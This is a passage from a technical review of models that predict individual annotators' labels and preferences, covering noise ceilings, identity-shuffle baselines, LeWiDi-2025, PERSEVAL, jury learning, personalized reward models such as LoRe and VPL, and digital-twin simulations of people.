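| Split among five raters | One vote matches the majority | A panel of up to three matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% |

A panel helps most when one person's decision differs from a fairly clear consensus. On a comment that divides people almost evenly, a few extra votes could easily favor either side. Such comments may still be worth discussing, because the disagreement can be a sign that the team's rule is unclear.

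The second test was closer to real moderation. Koshy and colleagues asked 34 crowdworkers to apply a rule against rudeness from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView. Each of the 3,280 training comments had only one label, as most cases in a moderation log do. This time, about 60% of cases had to go to panels to approach the consistency of full review. The model correctly predicted whether raters would largely agree on a comment in 62% of cases, which was as accurate as the crowdworkers' own guesses. Using the identities of the raters who had judged the comment made these predictions slightly worse, although it had improved them on the toxicity data.

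Six moderators from other communities tried Venire on real r/ChangeMyView comments while thinking aloud. Five said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, most often because the predictions differed from their own judgment. Some used the predictions to learn the community's norms, and one described the model as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions."

Venire avoids some of the problems of simulated juries because people with authority in the community make every decision. If the model is wrong, the team either spends time on an unnecessary panel or leaves a disputed case to one moderator, as it would have done without Venire. The predictions can still influence the outcome, because Koshy and colleagues warn that moderators may defer to the model. Several votes could then do little more than repeat one prediction. Voting might also replace some of the discussion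 that now happens in group chats.

Koshy and colleagues had not deployed Venire in a live community, and they list further issues to settle first. One is that moderators choose which cases they handle. If a moderator avoids political arguments, the log contains few of her decisions on them, and the model has to infer her view from other kinds of comments. Testing the model on more cases from the same log wouldn't reveal the resulting errors, because the test would also lack the cases she avoided.

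## Testing whether a model has learned personal standards

A rater model can predict people's labels well without learning much about their standards. It may have learned only how toxic comments are in general, or how often each person answers "toxic". To measure what else it has learned, a team has to compare it with simpler models on the same test labels. The team also has to check that the model's advantage over them disappears when the training data no longer show who gave which label.

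### The order of the tests

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train a model that sees only the item and predicts the same answer for everyone.
2. Add one number per rater for leniency.
3. Train the full rater model.
4. Shuffle the raters' identities in the training data and train the full model again.
5. Compare the scores with the noise ceiling from repeated labels.
6. Repeat the comparison on labels from a later session and on new topics.

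All the models should train on the same individual labels, so that none of the rater model's lead comes from a difference in training data.

In the earlier division of variance, the limits were 0.50 for an item-only model, 0.60 with leniency and 0.75 for any model. For a full rater model that reaches 0.68, the share of the stable pattern it has recovered is

(0.68 − 0.60) / (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.15 ≈ 0.53,

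or about half.

This calculation assumes that the model predicts item values and leniency perfectly, which real models don't. Suppose the item-only model reaches 0.43, adding leniency brings it to 0.52, and the full model reaches 0.60. The full model only matches the theoretical limit for leniency, but it explains 0.08 more than the leniency model the team trained. That gain is the better measure, provided the shuffled model doesn't show it too. The result also depends on how well the team knows the ceiling, since a gain of 0.08 would be 67% of the available stable pattern if the true ceiling were 0.72, but 44% if it were 0.78.

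### Two ways to shuffle identities

The simplest shuffle redistributes the labels on each item among the people who judged it. This keeps each item's soft label the same but removes each rater's leniency and any stable pattern in their judgments. A rater model trained on the shuffled labels should do no better than the item-only model on real test labels. If it does better, its extra parameters are helping in some way unrelated to individual raters.

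A stricter shuffle preserves leniency. The team subtracts each rater's leniency from her score, swaps the remainders between raters of the same item, and adds back each recipient's own leniency. Suppose A, with a leniency of 5, scored a sarcastic comment 76, and C, with a leniency of −5, scored it 30. Without leniency their scores are 71 and 35, so after the swap A has 40 and C has 66. A model that scored 0.68 with the real identities should fall to about 0.60. If it stays near 0.68, the extra 0.08 didn't come from personal patterns. Repeating the shuffle 20 times gives a significance test, because if identities made no difference, the score with real identities would be higher than all 20 shuffled scores only one time in 21.

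Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled demographic groups for the same purpose when they tested group membership. Another check, which needs no further training, is to give the trained model the wrong person's ID at test time. This shows whether the model uses the ID, but not whether a model without real identities could do as well.

Yes/no labels make leniency and stable pattern harder to separate. In the opening example with the steady pair, A and B called both the plain insults and the sarcasm toxic, while C, D and E objected only to the insults. A and B may object to sarcasm specifically, but they would give the same labels if everyone ranked sarcasm between harmless comments and insults and the two of them simply had a lower threshold for "toxic". A leniency offset for each rater could therefore reproduce all 75 labels. To show a stable pattern, the team needs items on which the raters'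 order of strictness reverses, such as a mild insult that A accepts and C rejects.

### Later sessions and new topics

To avoid mistaking a passing mood for a standard, the team could train on each rater's first session and test on new comments they label two weeks later. If the gain over the leniency model shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03, either most of the seemingly stable pattern lasted only for the session, or the raters changed their minds in between.

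A team could test how general the learned pattern is by leaving every comment about football out of training and then testing on those comments. If A objects to sarcasm of all kinds, a model that has learned this should predict her objections to sarcastic comments about a match. A model that has only connected her objections with words like "church" and "prayer" will fail. Failure on a new topic shows that the team shouldn't rely on the model's predictions there. It doesn't show that A is inconsistent, since she may mind sarcasm only when it is about religion.

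### High scores without a personal standard

If a rater answers "toxic" 80% of the time, a model can predict 80% of that rater's labels without reading the comments, by always answering "toxic". Suppose half of the raters are like this and the other half answer "toxic" 20% of the time. Predicting the same answer for everybody gives 50% accuracy, while predicting each rater's more common answer gives 80%. A rater model that raises accuracy from 50% to 80% may therefore have learned only which half each rater belongs to. The right baseline is to predict each rater's most frequent label rather than the dataset's.

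A team can also remove leniency from the comparison by calculating ROC AUC separately for each rater and averaging the scores. A leniency offset doesn't change the order of a rater's predictions, so it can't improve this average. Any improvement over the item-only model has to come from a stable pattern or from better predictions of the items themselves. If the team pools all raters' labels into one ROC AUC, the offset helps again, because the model can rank a strict rater's labels above a lenient rater's.

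Splitting the data by label instead of by item is another trap. With five labels per item and 5% of labels in the test set, the item behind each test label has, on average, nearly four other labels in the training set. The model can guess A's label from what B, C and D said about the same comment. This is reasonable if the goal is to fill the empty cells in an existing table, but the result is weak evidence of how well the model predicts labels for comments nobody has judged. Giving an item-only model the same training labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rater model can learn that A usually agrees with B and copy B's answer, which an item-only model can't do.

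Pooled scores can also hide poor predictions for raters who gave few labels. Suppose ten raters gave 900 labels each and 100 raters gave ten each. If the model is right 85% of the time for the first group and 55% for the second, its pooled accuracy is 82%, but its accuracy averaged over raters is 58%.

### LeWiDi-2025 and its baselines

The LeWiDi-2025 competition is the broadest recent comparison of rater models built by different teams. Leonardelli and colleagues received predictions from 15 teams on four datasets. One was the sarcasm corpus, and another was an irony dataset with 18,778 exchanges in nine languages and 506 raters. The other two, on paraphrase and entailment, had 500 items and four raters each.

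The metrics depend on the task and the kind of label. For individual labels, irony and entailment use the error rate, while sarcasm and paraphrase use the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the range of the scale. For soft labels, irony and entailment use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Sarcasm and paraphrase use the Wasserstein distance, which weights misplaced probability by how far it would have to move along the scale to match the actual distribution.

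Raters scored the exchange of "hi!" and "hi" 1, 3, 1 and 2 for sarcasm. A system that predicts 4 for everyone and one that predicts 6 both have a Manhattan distance of 2. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, so only Wasserstein distance is higher for the system that was further off.

Lower scores in the table are better. The most-frequent baseline gives every item the most common label or distribution from the training data.

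| Dataset | Prediction | Random baseline | Most-frequent baseline | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | individual labels | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 | Opt-ICL |
| Irony | individual labels | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 | Opt-ICL |
| Paraphrase | individual labels | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.080 | twinhter |
| Entailment | individual labels | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.124 | twinhter |
| Sarcasm | soft labels | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 | Opt-ICL |
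| Irony | soft labels | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 | Opt-ICL |
| Paraphrase | soft labels | 3.350 | 3.231 | 0.983 | twinhter |
| Entailment | soft labels | 0.676 | 0.595 | 0.233 | twinhter |

In each soft-label row, at least one other system was statistically tied with the best. The top three systems overall, Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter, predicted individual labels first and then combined them into soft labels.

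On the irony corpus, Opt-ICL was the only system to beat the most-frequent baseline significantly on individual labels, getting 71.1% right compared with 68.4% for the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made the task hard. But the sarcasm corpus has more raters and far fewer labels from each, about 37 compared with 186 in the irony corpus, and the systems did better there relative to the baseline. The six-point sarcasm scale may leave more room for differences in how people use it.

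The competition had no noise ceiling, so we don't know how much better a system could have done on irony. If people repeated their irony labels 75% of the time, as they did in Abercrombie and colleagues' tasks, the lowest possible error would be between 0.146 and 0.25. Opt-ICL would have closed between 16% and 41% of the gap between the baseline's error and that minimum. That range is too wide to tell whether the remaining errors come mostly from noise or from standards the system failed to learn.

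The baselines are also weak for sarcasm and paraphrase. When the score is an average distance, the best single guess is the median label rather than the most frequent one, and a separate median for each rater would be better still. Opt-ICL's predictions for sarcasm were off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Without a baseline that accounts for each rater's leniency, this improvement could mainly reflect knowledge of which raters tend to give high scores.

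The large gains on paraphrase and entailment may also come from the raters' written explanations. The four raters in these datasets explained each label, and the leading systems used the explanations. Explanations of training labels are useful evidence about a rater's standard, but a test of personal standards has to withhold explanations of the test labels, because they can give away the answer.

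Leonardelli and colleagues also acknowledge that the results don't show how well the systems would work for new raters, because the test data includes only raters seen in training.

### PERSEVAL's separation of annotators and users

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing models on new people. It separates the annotators, whose labels train the model, from the users, whose labels test it. The model may receive a user's traits, such as gender or age group, or only an ID. An ID alone doesn't help with new people, so the framework also allows the model to adapt to each user with a few of their labels, either during training or when it makes predictions.

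PERSEVAL also measures the effect of sharing texts between training and test data. In the standard version, the annotators' training labels don't cover any text from the test set. In the extended version they can, so the model may have seen how other people labeled the same text. The table compares the F1 scores of a text-only RoBERTa with those of one that also receives user IDs and adaptation labels during training.

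| Dataset | New texts, text only | New texts, with IDs | Shared texts, text only | Shared texts, with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.555 | 0.534 | 0.579 | 0.586 |
| Abusive tweets about Brexit | 0.567 | 0.512 | 0.592 | 0.554 |
| Hate speech | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.697 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.681 |
| Chatbot safety | 0.340 | 0.434 | 0.440 | 0.456 |

On irony and offensive tweets, annotator IDs helped only when other annotators had labeled the same texts in training. This would be expected if the model used those annotators' labels rather than a personal standard it could apply to new texts. However, the differences are small enough that they could come from variation between training runs.

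Chatbot safety is the exception, with a gain of 0.094 on new texts. Its raters all judged the same 350 conversations, so a text-only model had few different texts to learn from. The rater IDs may have helped the model learn who tends to call conversations harmful. Lo and colleagues compared the rater model directly with the text-only one, so how much this contributed to the gain is unknown.

The framework calculates F1 over all labels, and also separately for each user, text and trait before averaging. On the offensive tweets, IDs made no difference to the overall F1 for new texts but raised F1 averaged across users from 0.591 to 0.597. Reporting both figures makes it harder for a few annotators who labeled many texts to determine the result.

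Lo and colleagues also tested two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, with five of a user's past labels in the prompt. On the Brexit tweets, the examples lowered Llama's F1 from 0.502 to 0.330 but raised Mixtral's from 0.255 to 0.448. They report that every approach beat the baseline except Mixtral on hate speech, but their results contain several other exceptions, including this drop for Llama.

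The examples made the models' answers vary more between demographic groups, but didn't consistently bring the distribution of answers closer to that of real people. More varied predictions are therefore not evidence that a model has learned anyone's standard.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, tested whether the best of five rater models is still the best under a different metric. The models differ only in the information they receive about the rater. One receives an ID token that identifies the rater, another a "passport" token that represents the rater's demographic details, and a third a composite token that averages the texts the rater gave a particular label. The other two combine the composite token with either the ID or the passport token.

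The table gives results for sarcasm and paraphrase. Lower distances and higher F1 and ROC AUC scores (here out of 100) are better.

| Model | Sarcasm distance | Sarcasm F1 | Sarcasm ROC AUC | Paraphrase distance | Paraphrase F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.228 | 23.1 | 67.2 | 0.350 | 8.8 |
| Passport | 0.232 | 23.4 | 66.4 | 0.340 | 14.5 |
| Composite | 0.229 | 23.2 | 64.9 | 0.310 | 16.5 |
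| Composite and ID | 0.227 | 23.8 | 65.2 | 0.340 | 11.1 |
| Composite and passport | 0.226 | 23.4 | 65.4 | 0.290 | 11.3 |

On sarcasm, a different model does best on each metric. On paraphrase, the model with the smallest distance ranks third on F1. The rankings can differ because F1 counts only exact matches. If a rater gave a pair of questions a 5, predictions of 4 and −5 are equally wrong under F1, but the distance is much smaller for 4.

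The conclusion that the ranking depends on the metric is sound for sarcasm, but the differences are tiny. The evidence is weaker for paraphrase, because the distances come from the competition's test data and the F1 scores seem to come from the smaller development set, where the composite model was best by both measures. The choice of data can matter as much as the metric. For irony, the model with composite and passport tokens had the lowest error on the development data (0.318) but the highest of the five on the test data (0.353).

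For entailment, the same five numbers appear once as error rates, where lower is better, and once as F1 scores, where higher is better. One set is probably mislabeled, so the apparent change in ranking there isn't meaningful. To claim that one rater model is better than another, a team should choose the metric in advance and check that the lead is larger than the variation between training runs and between data samples.

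### Who the models predict badly

Average scores don't show whether rater models work equally well for everyone. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models do worse for people who disagree more with others and for people who labeled fewer texts. Their comparison is by far the largest of its kind, with 15 algorithms and 46 English datasets. The algorithms include multi-task heads, several methods from recommender systems, and simple averages.

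They measured a rater's disagreement as the share of other raters who gave a different label to the same text, averaged over the texts she labeled in the training data. Her sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that she didn't label. They then fitted a regression:

error = α + β₁ × disagreement + β₂ × sparsity + γ × number of test labels + remainder.

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual labels, divided by the squared range of the scale. Each combination of algorithm and dataset has its own α, so the regression compares raters within the same dataset and algorithm. The three rater measures are in standard deviations, and the number of test labels is on a logarithmic scale.

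Prediction error was 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for a rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher. For yes/no predictions, that would mean 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms and when they resampled the families of datasets. The coefficient for sparsity was 0.001 (−0.001 to 0.003), not significantly different from zero.

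Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms tend to favor people with popular opinions. But careless raters also disagree with others. Suppose everyone else agrees about each comment in a set. Rater A disagrees with them on 30% of the comments and would give the same labels if asked again. Rater F agrees with them on 40% of the comments and guesses on the other 60%. Half of those guesses happen to match the others' labels, so F also disagrees on 30%.

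| | A, a consistent dissenter | F, who often guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | 30% | 30% |
| Error of a model that predicts everyone else's answer | 30% | 30% |
| Repeat agreement | 100% | 70% |
| Lowest possible error | 0% | 30% |

A and F look identical in the regression. The model is at fault for its errors on A, because a better model could predict her labels perfectly, but no model could do better than 30% for F. Asking annotators to label the same items again would distinguish the two. If the model's error still rose with how often annotators disagreed with others, even among annotators who were equally consistent with themselves, that would be much stronger evidence of a bias against unpopular standards.

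The researchers may have discarded some evidence of this kind when they cleaned the data. They merged duplicate texts and, where the labels conflicted, kept one label at random. Their tables have one cell per rater and text, so a conflict means that a rater labeled the same text differently on two occasions.

The data split also makes the association with disagreement likely. Every test text appeared in training with at least one label from another rater. An algorithm that predicts the average of those labels will almost inevitably do worse for raters who depart from that average, whether or not they have standards of their own. Testing on entirely new texts would better show how well a model has learned each rater's view.

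Lowmanstone and colleagues' result about sparsity comes from comparing people who happened to label different numbers of texts, not from an experiment on how much data a rater model needs. Someone who labels 500 texts may be faster, more careless or more experienced than someone who labels 20, and any of these differences could hide a benefit from the additional labels. The regression also controls for the number of test labels. People with many test labels usually have many training labels too, so this control removes some of the variation in the number of training labels, whose effect the regression is supposed to estimate.

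Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational, but they suggest that people who withhold data are unlikely to get worse predictions as a result. A direct test would train on 20, 50, 100 and 200 labels from each of the same people and score every version on the same later labels. Until someone runs this test at scale, the result is weak grounds for collecting fewer labels per person, especially since AART and multi-task heads were less accurate for the raters with the fewest labels.

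Lowmanstone and colleagues' advice to dataset builders is also questionable. They suggest concentrating on guidelines that increase agreement, because models do better for people who agree. That makes sense for a team that wants one policy applied, but a team that wants to model personal standards would be improving its scores by removing the differences it set out to learn.

### What jury learning's gain could consist of

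Jury learning produced one of the largest published gains from modeling individuals. Average error fell from 0.90 for an item-only model to 0.81 with group information and 0.61 with rater IDs as well. The test comments were all new, so the gain can't be explained by comments shared between the training and test data. But in their evaluation, Gordon and colleagues don't report results for a version with only a leniency offset or one with shuffled rater identities, so the published figures can't show how much of the gain comes from raters' overall leniency and how much from other stable patterns in their judgments.

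The data came from Kumar and colleagues' *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), whose results suggest that leniency is a large part of the explanation. Gordon and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that adding a positive or negative offset for each rater had already made predictions "far more accurate" than those of a standard classifier. Kumar and colleagues report that personal tuning improved accuracy by 86% on average. Their baseline was existing classifiers such as the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, so the figure can't be compared directly with the drop from 0.90 to 0.61. *Controversy and Conformity* (2021) similarly found that simple measures of how much a person conforms with others were enough to beat a general model of aggressive language.

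Differences in people's leniency probably don't explain the whole gain. If errors were normally distributed, reducing the average error from 0.90 to 0.61 would reduce the error variance from 1.27 to 0.58. For perfectly estimated offsets to account for that difference of 0.69, leniency would need a standard deviation of about 0.83 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale. This estimate is crude because toxicity scores aren't normally distributed. More than half of the comments had a median score of zero.

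Some of the improvement from group information may also come from differences in leniency between groups. Kumar and colleagues found that people who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, compared with people who considered it unimportant. LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of other people. These odds reflect how readily people call any comment toxic, not which comments they object to.

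Raters who agree that a comment is toxic may well object to different things in it. When all five raters called a comment toxic, they chose identical reasons, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time. But each rater answered only once, so the data can't show whether they would give the same reasons again.

Kumar and colleagues had five people label each block of 20 comments, in random order, during a short session. If someone labeled only one block, their training and test labels come from the same session, so some of the gain from rater IDs may reflect a passing mood rather than a personal standard.

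The test set also had only about two labels per person (24,545 labels from 11,262 people). That is enough to measure the average error but not to tell which people's standards the model had learned. Since the dataset is public, anyone could add the leniency-only and shuffled models to the comparison. Estimating a noise ceiling and testing on a later session would require new labels from the same people.

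## Aligning a model to one person's judgments

A forum can use a model of rater A's judgments to assess existing comments, and a chatbot developer can use one to decide what the chatbot writes. The developer might generate 20 replies to A's question and show her the one with the highest predicted approval, or train the chatbot to write replies that score well. Either way, the model of A replaces the single reward model that developers usually train on everybody's preferences.

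Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the appeal of modeling individuals with an example. If 51% of people prefer reply 1 and 49% prefer reply 2, showing everyone reply 1 disappoints almost half of them. A chatbot that knew who was asking could please everyone, but only if each person prefers the same reply every time. If each person instead picks reply 1 on 51% of occasions, even a perfect model of their preferences will show them the wrong reply 49% of the time.

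### A personal reward for pairs of replies

Most preference data records which of two replies a person chose. The standard model of such choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every reply a score called a reward and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. The personal version gives person j her own rewards:

P(person j prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(rⱼ(x, y₁) − rⱼ(x, y₂)).

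Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the replies, and σ again turns log-odds into a probability. If A's rewards for the two replies are 1.6 and 0.5, the difference is 1.1, so she picks the first reply 75% of the time.

Leniency has no effect on these choices, because adding 5 to all of A's rewards leaves every difference unchanged. If a personal model predicts her choices on new pairs better than an equally capable shared model does, the gain should come from her stable pattern or from a habit such as picking whichever reply appears first. The formula also allows for occasion noise. Someone who picks one reply in a pair with 75% probability will repeat her choice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, and no model can correctly predict her choice on that pair more than 75% of the time.

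### Shared features with personal weights

Three research groups published almost the same design in March and April 2025. Besides Barreto and colleagues, they were Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. Each describes a reply by a short list of learned features, φ(x, y), and each person by a list of weights:

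rⱼ(x, y) = wⱼ · φ(x, y).

Suppose one feature measures detail and another measures irony. A's weights are 0.5 and −1, while C's are 0.5 and 0.5. A detailed reply with an ironic joke has features (2, 1), and a plain, shorter reply has (1, 0). A's rewards are 0 for the ironic reply and 0.5 for the plain one, so she prefers the plain reply with 62% probability. C's rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, so C prefers the ironic reply with 73% probability.

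Training finds the features and everybody's weights together by minimizing

loss = −Σ log σ(wⱼ · [φ(x, chosen reply) − φ(x, rejected reply)]).

For a new person, the system freezes the features and fits only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression on a few comparisons. This fit can't get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. Training the features and weights jointly is harder, because many combinations of the two explain the data equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues found that joint training gave erratic results unless they started from a singular value decomposition of the choices and penalized large weights.

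LoRe requires a person's weights to be positive and add up to 1. A low weight can represent someone who cares little about a feature, but the model can represent dislike only if it has also learned an opposite feature. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights but shrink them toward zero, so with no answers from A, their model predicts that she is indifferent between any two replies. It would be better to shrink the weights toward the average person's, since most people agree that some replies are bad.

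Barreto and colleagues also derived how the budget for training data should be divided. With m people and n comparisons from each, the gap between a given model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population has a bound roughly proportional to

√[(variance within people / n + variance between people) / m].

Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the error that comes from variance within people. Suppose that variance is 0.20 and the variance between people is 0.05. With 12,000 comparisons in total, the standard error of the average is 0.010 if 600 people make 20 each and 0.029 if 60 people make 200 each. Recruiting many people is therefore better for learning features that will suit newcomers, but it doesn't help estimate A's own weights, because the system still needs A's answers for that.

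An experiment with simulated raters supports keeping rater identities in training. When a reward model was trained without identities and only its last layer was refitted to each new person, it did no better than the same model without personalization. The features it learned from pooled preferences evidently didn't capture what people disagreed about.

### A hidden description inferred from a few answers

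Variational preference learning (VPL) adapts a reward model to each person without fitting new weights. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that turns a few of a person's comparisons into a hidden description, z, which is a list of numbers. The reward model takes z as input along with the request and reply. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number, so its output can also represent uncertainty about the person.

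Training maximizes

average of log P(person's choice | z) − β × KL(q(z | her answers), p(z)).

The average runs over values of z drawn from q, the encoder's distribution for that person. KL measures how far q is from p, a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. Much like shrinkage, the penalty discourages the encoder from moving q far from p unless doing so helps predict choices. The encoder can handle a new person without further training, using only their answers, usually two to eight in the language experiments.

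However, the penalty can teach the model to ignore people's differences. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder sometimes gave everyone nearly the same description, so the model learned one reward for all of them. They blame noisy, complicated feedback and a reward model that can predict most choices from the replies alone. This happened with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a simple dataset about pets, even though a three-billion-parameter version had worked on it.

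They detected the failure by reversing every choice a person had made and giving the result to the encoder. If the encoder worked, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed about the same. If it had failed, both the mean and the variance stayed the same. Kim and Kim's remedy adds a loss that rewards the encoder for reversing the sign of the mean while preserving the variance, and they report less frequent failure and better predictions. The reversal test takes little enough compute for any team to run, but it only shows that the encoder's description of a person depends on that person's answers, including any given by mistake.

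### Results on real people

The largest test on actual people used PRISM, the collection of scored chatbot conversations. Bose and colleagues split 1,286 participants into two halves. They learned the features from one half, then treated the other half as new people and fitted each person's weights using about four comparisons on average. They also tested 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each model predicted a person's choice on pairs it had not trained on.

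| Data | People | Comparisons from each | One reward for all | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | familiar | about 4 | 64.0% | 64.6% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | new | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | familiar | 150 | 63.2% | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | new | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

LoRe gained 10 points for new PRISM participants from four comparisons, but only 2.4 points for new Reddit workers from 50, even though 50 answers should reveal more about a person. PRISM participants came from 75 countries and wrote their own requests, so their tastes may have differed more than the workers' views on summaries. Alternatively, LoRe's several features may predict shared preferences better than a single reward does. Its accuracy for new people rose as it received more of their comparisons, but that fits both explanations, because more answers would also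 move their weights toward values that suit most people. Scoring each person with another person's weights would separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include this control.

Four answers are also a weak basis for modeling a person. At the 14.6% slip rate calculated earlier, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the four is a slip.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether people liked the personalized replies, which is closer to the real goal. Each of 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of replies. The system learned from the first 15 pairs, and each of the other 15 contained a reply tailored to the volunteer and GPT-4o's ordinary one. Volunteers chose the tailored reply 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

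If that interval describes variation between volunteers, their win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With 15 comparisons per volunteer, chance alone would produce only about 12 points, so the real benefit probably varied widely, and the ordinary reply may have been better for some volunteers. The test also didn't include replies tailored to someone else, so the tailored replies could have won through changes most people like, such as more detail, rather than by matching each volunteer's personal standard.

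*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a reward model that applies the same 12 weights to everyone but takes each person's stored memories as input. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences between replies to people's own questions, compared with 59.6% for a language model used as a judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. A personal reward model should have to outperform a shared model of this kind, not just an off-the-shelf one.

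### Results on simulated users

Simulated users can produce larger gains with few comparisons. The table shows how often each model predicted a simulated user's choices.

| Simulated users | Comparisons from each | One reward for all | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues: mixtures of ten reward models | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Poddar and colleagues: one type values helpfulness, the other honesty | 2 to 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |

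Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalized replies directly, using a language model to simulate people with two traits each. After ten comparisons from each simulated person, the personalized replies beat the original model's 83% of the time. The researchers reported a gain in win rate of more than 25% over a single shared reward.

The preferences of these simulated users are easier to learn than those of real people. Bose and colleagues created their users from weighted sums of reward scores, the same structure that LoRe assumes. These users also never contradict themselves. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which their two types of user agreed, so a shared reward could hardly do better than chance. Shenfeld and colleagues also report results on PRISM, but a language model supplied those preferences because PRISM's participants had not judged the same pairs.

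Barreto and colleagues modeled users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as length and the number of adverbs. Their model predicted about 70% of new users' choices from ten comparisons and adapted well with 30. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in the prompt.

Choosing the comparisons carefully can save some of the person's time. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pair whose predicted outcome could change most given the remaining uncertainty about the weights. In simulation, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. But a real person may have no firm view on the pair that is most informative to the model, so her answer could be close to random.

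### Simulations of individuals and normalized accuracy

Some researchers try to predict a person's answers to almost any question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered survey questions as each person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers calculated

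normalized accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly ÷ share of answers the person repeated.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, the simulations correctly predicted about 69% of people's answers. People repeated about 81% of their own answers when asked again, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Simulations that received only demographic information reached 71% on this relative measure.

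Dividing by repeat agreement is a sensible correction for noise, but it can make a model look closer to perfect than it is. Suppose a model predicts 72% of A's yes/no answers and A repeats 80% of them. Normalized accuracy is 72/80 = 90%. But if A is equally likely to slip on every question, the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could expect, is 88.7%, and the model has reached 72/88.7 = 81% of it. The ceiling falls to 80% only if A answers some questions at random and the rest with complete consistency. A normalized accuracy of 100% is therefore not necessarily the maximum, since a model that always predicted A's usual answer could reach 111%.

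The ratio also counts correct answers that anyone could guess. If predicting the most common answer to each question were right 60% of the time, the model would have gained 12 points over that baseline, out of a possible 20 to 28.7. Despite its score of 90%, it would have learned 42% to 60% of what there was to learn about A beyond the common answer.

Real results can change just as much depending on how the ceiling is calculated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people repeated comparisons on which they had a strong preference, they gave the same answer 73.9% of the time. If that figure is the ceiling, the model's 72.8% accuracy is 99% of it, which would suggest there was almost nothing left to learn. If people instead make random errors at the same rate on every comparison, the ceiling is 84.6% and the model reached 86% of it. Even this second estimate is uncertain because people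 repeated so few comparisons.

A 2025 test of such simulations, which researchers call digital twins, was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues, compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. This doesn't contradict the 85% figure, because a correlation across people doesn't measure how well the twins predict what people in general answer. Detailed personal information helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a specific person's exact answer.

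### When the model is steadier than the person

A model of a person may be more useful than the person's own latest judgment because it applies their way of judging more consistently than they do. Lewis Goldberg gave the classic demonstration in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Working from personality-test profiles, 29 clinical psychologists had rated whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each psychologist's ratings. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the models' had a correlation of 0.31.

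Removing noise can produce a gain of this size. If a quarter of the variance in someone's ratings is occasion noise, removing it multiplies their correlation with the truth by 1/√0.75 ≈ 1.15, which would raise 0.28 to 0.32. But the models may not have needed to learn much about each psychologist. Robyn Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that weights chosen at random, apart from their signs, reached a correlation of 0.30 on the same task.

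A steady model also repeats a person's consistent mistakes. If A usually takes dry humor for hostility, her model will do so even in the cases where she would have noticed the joke. Goldberg could check his models against diagnoses, but a preference between two replies usually has no outside answer to check against. A steadier model is therefore closer to A's usual choice, but not necessarily to a better one.

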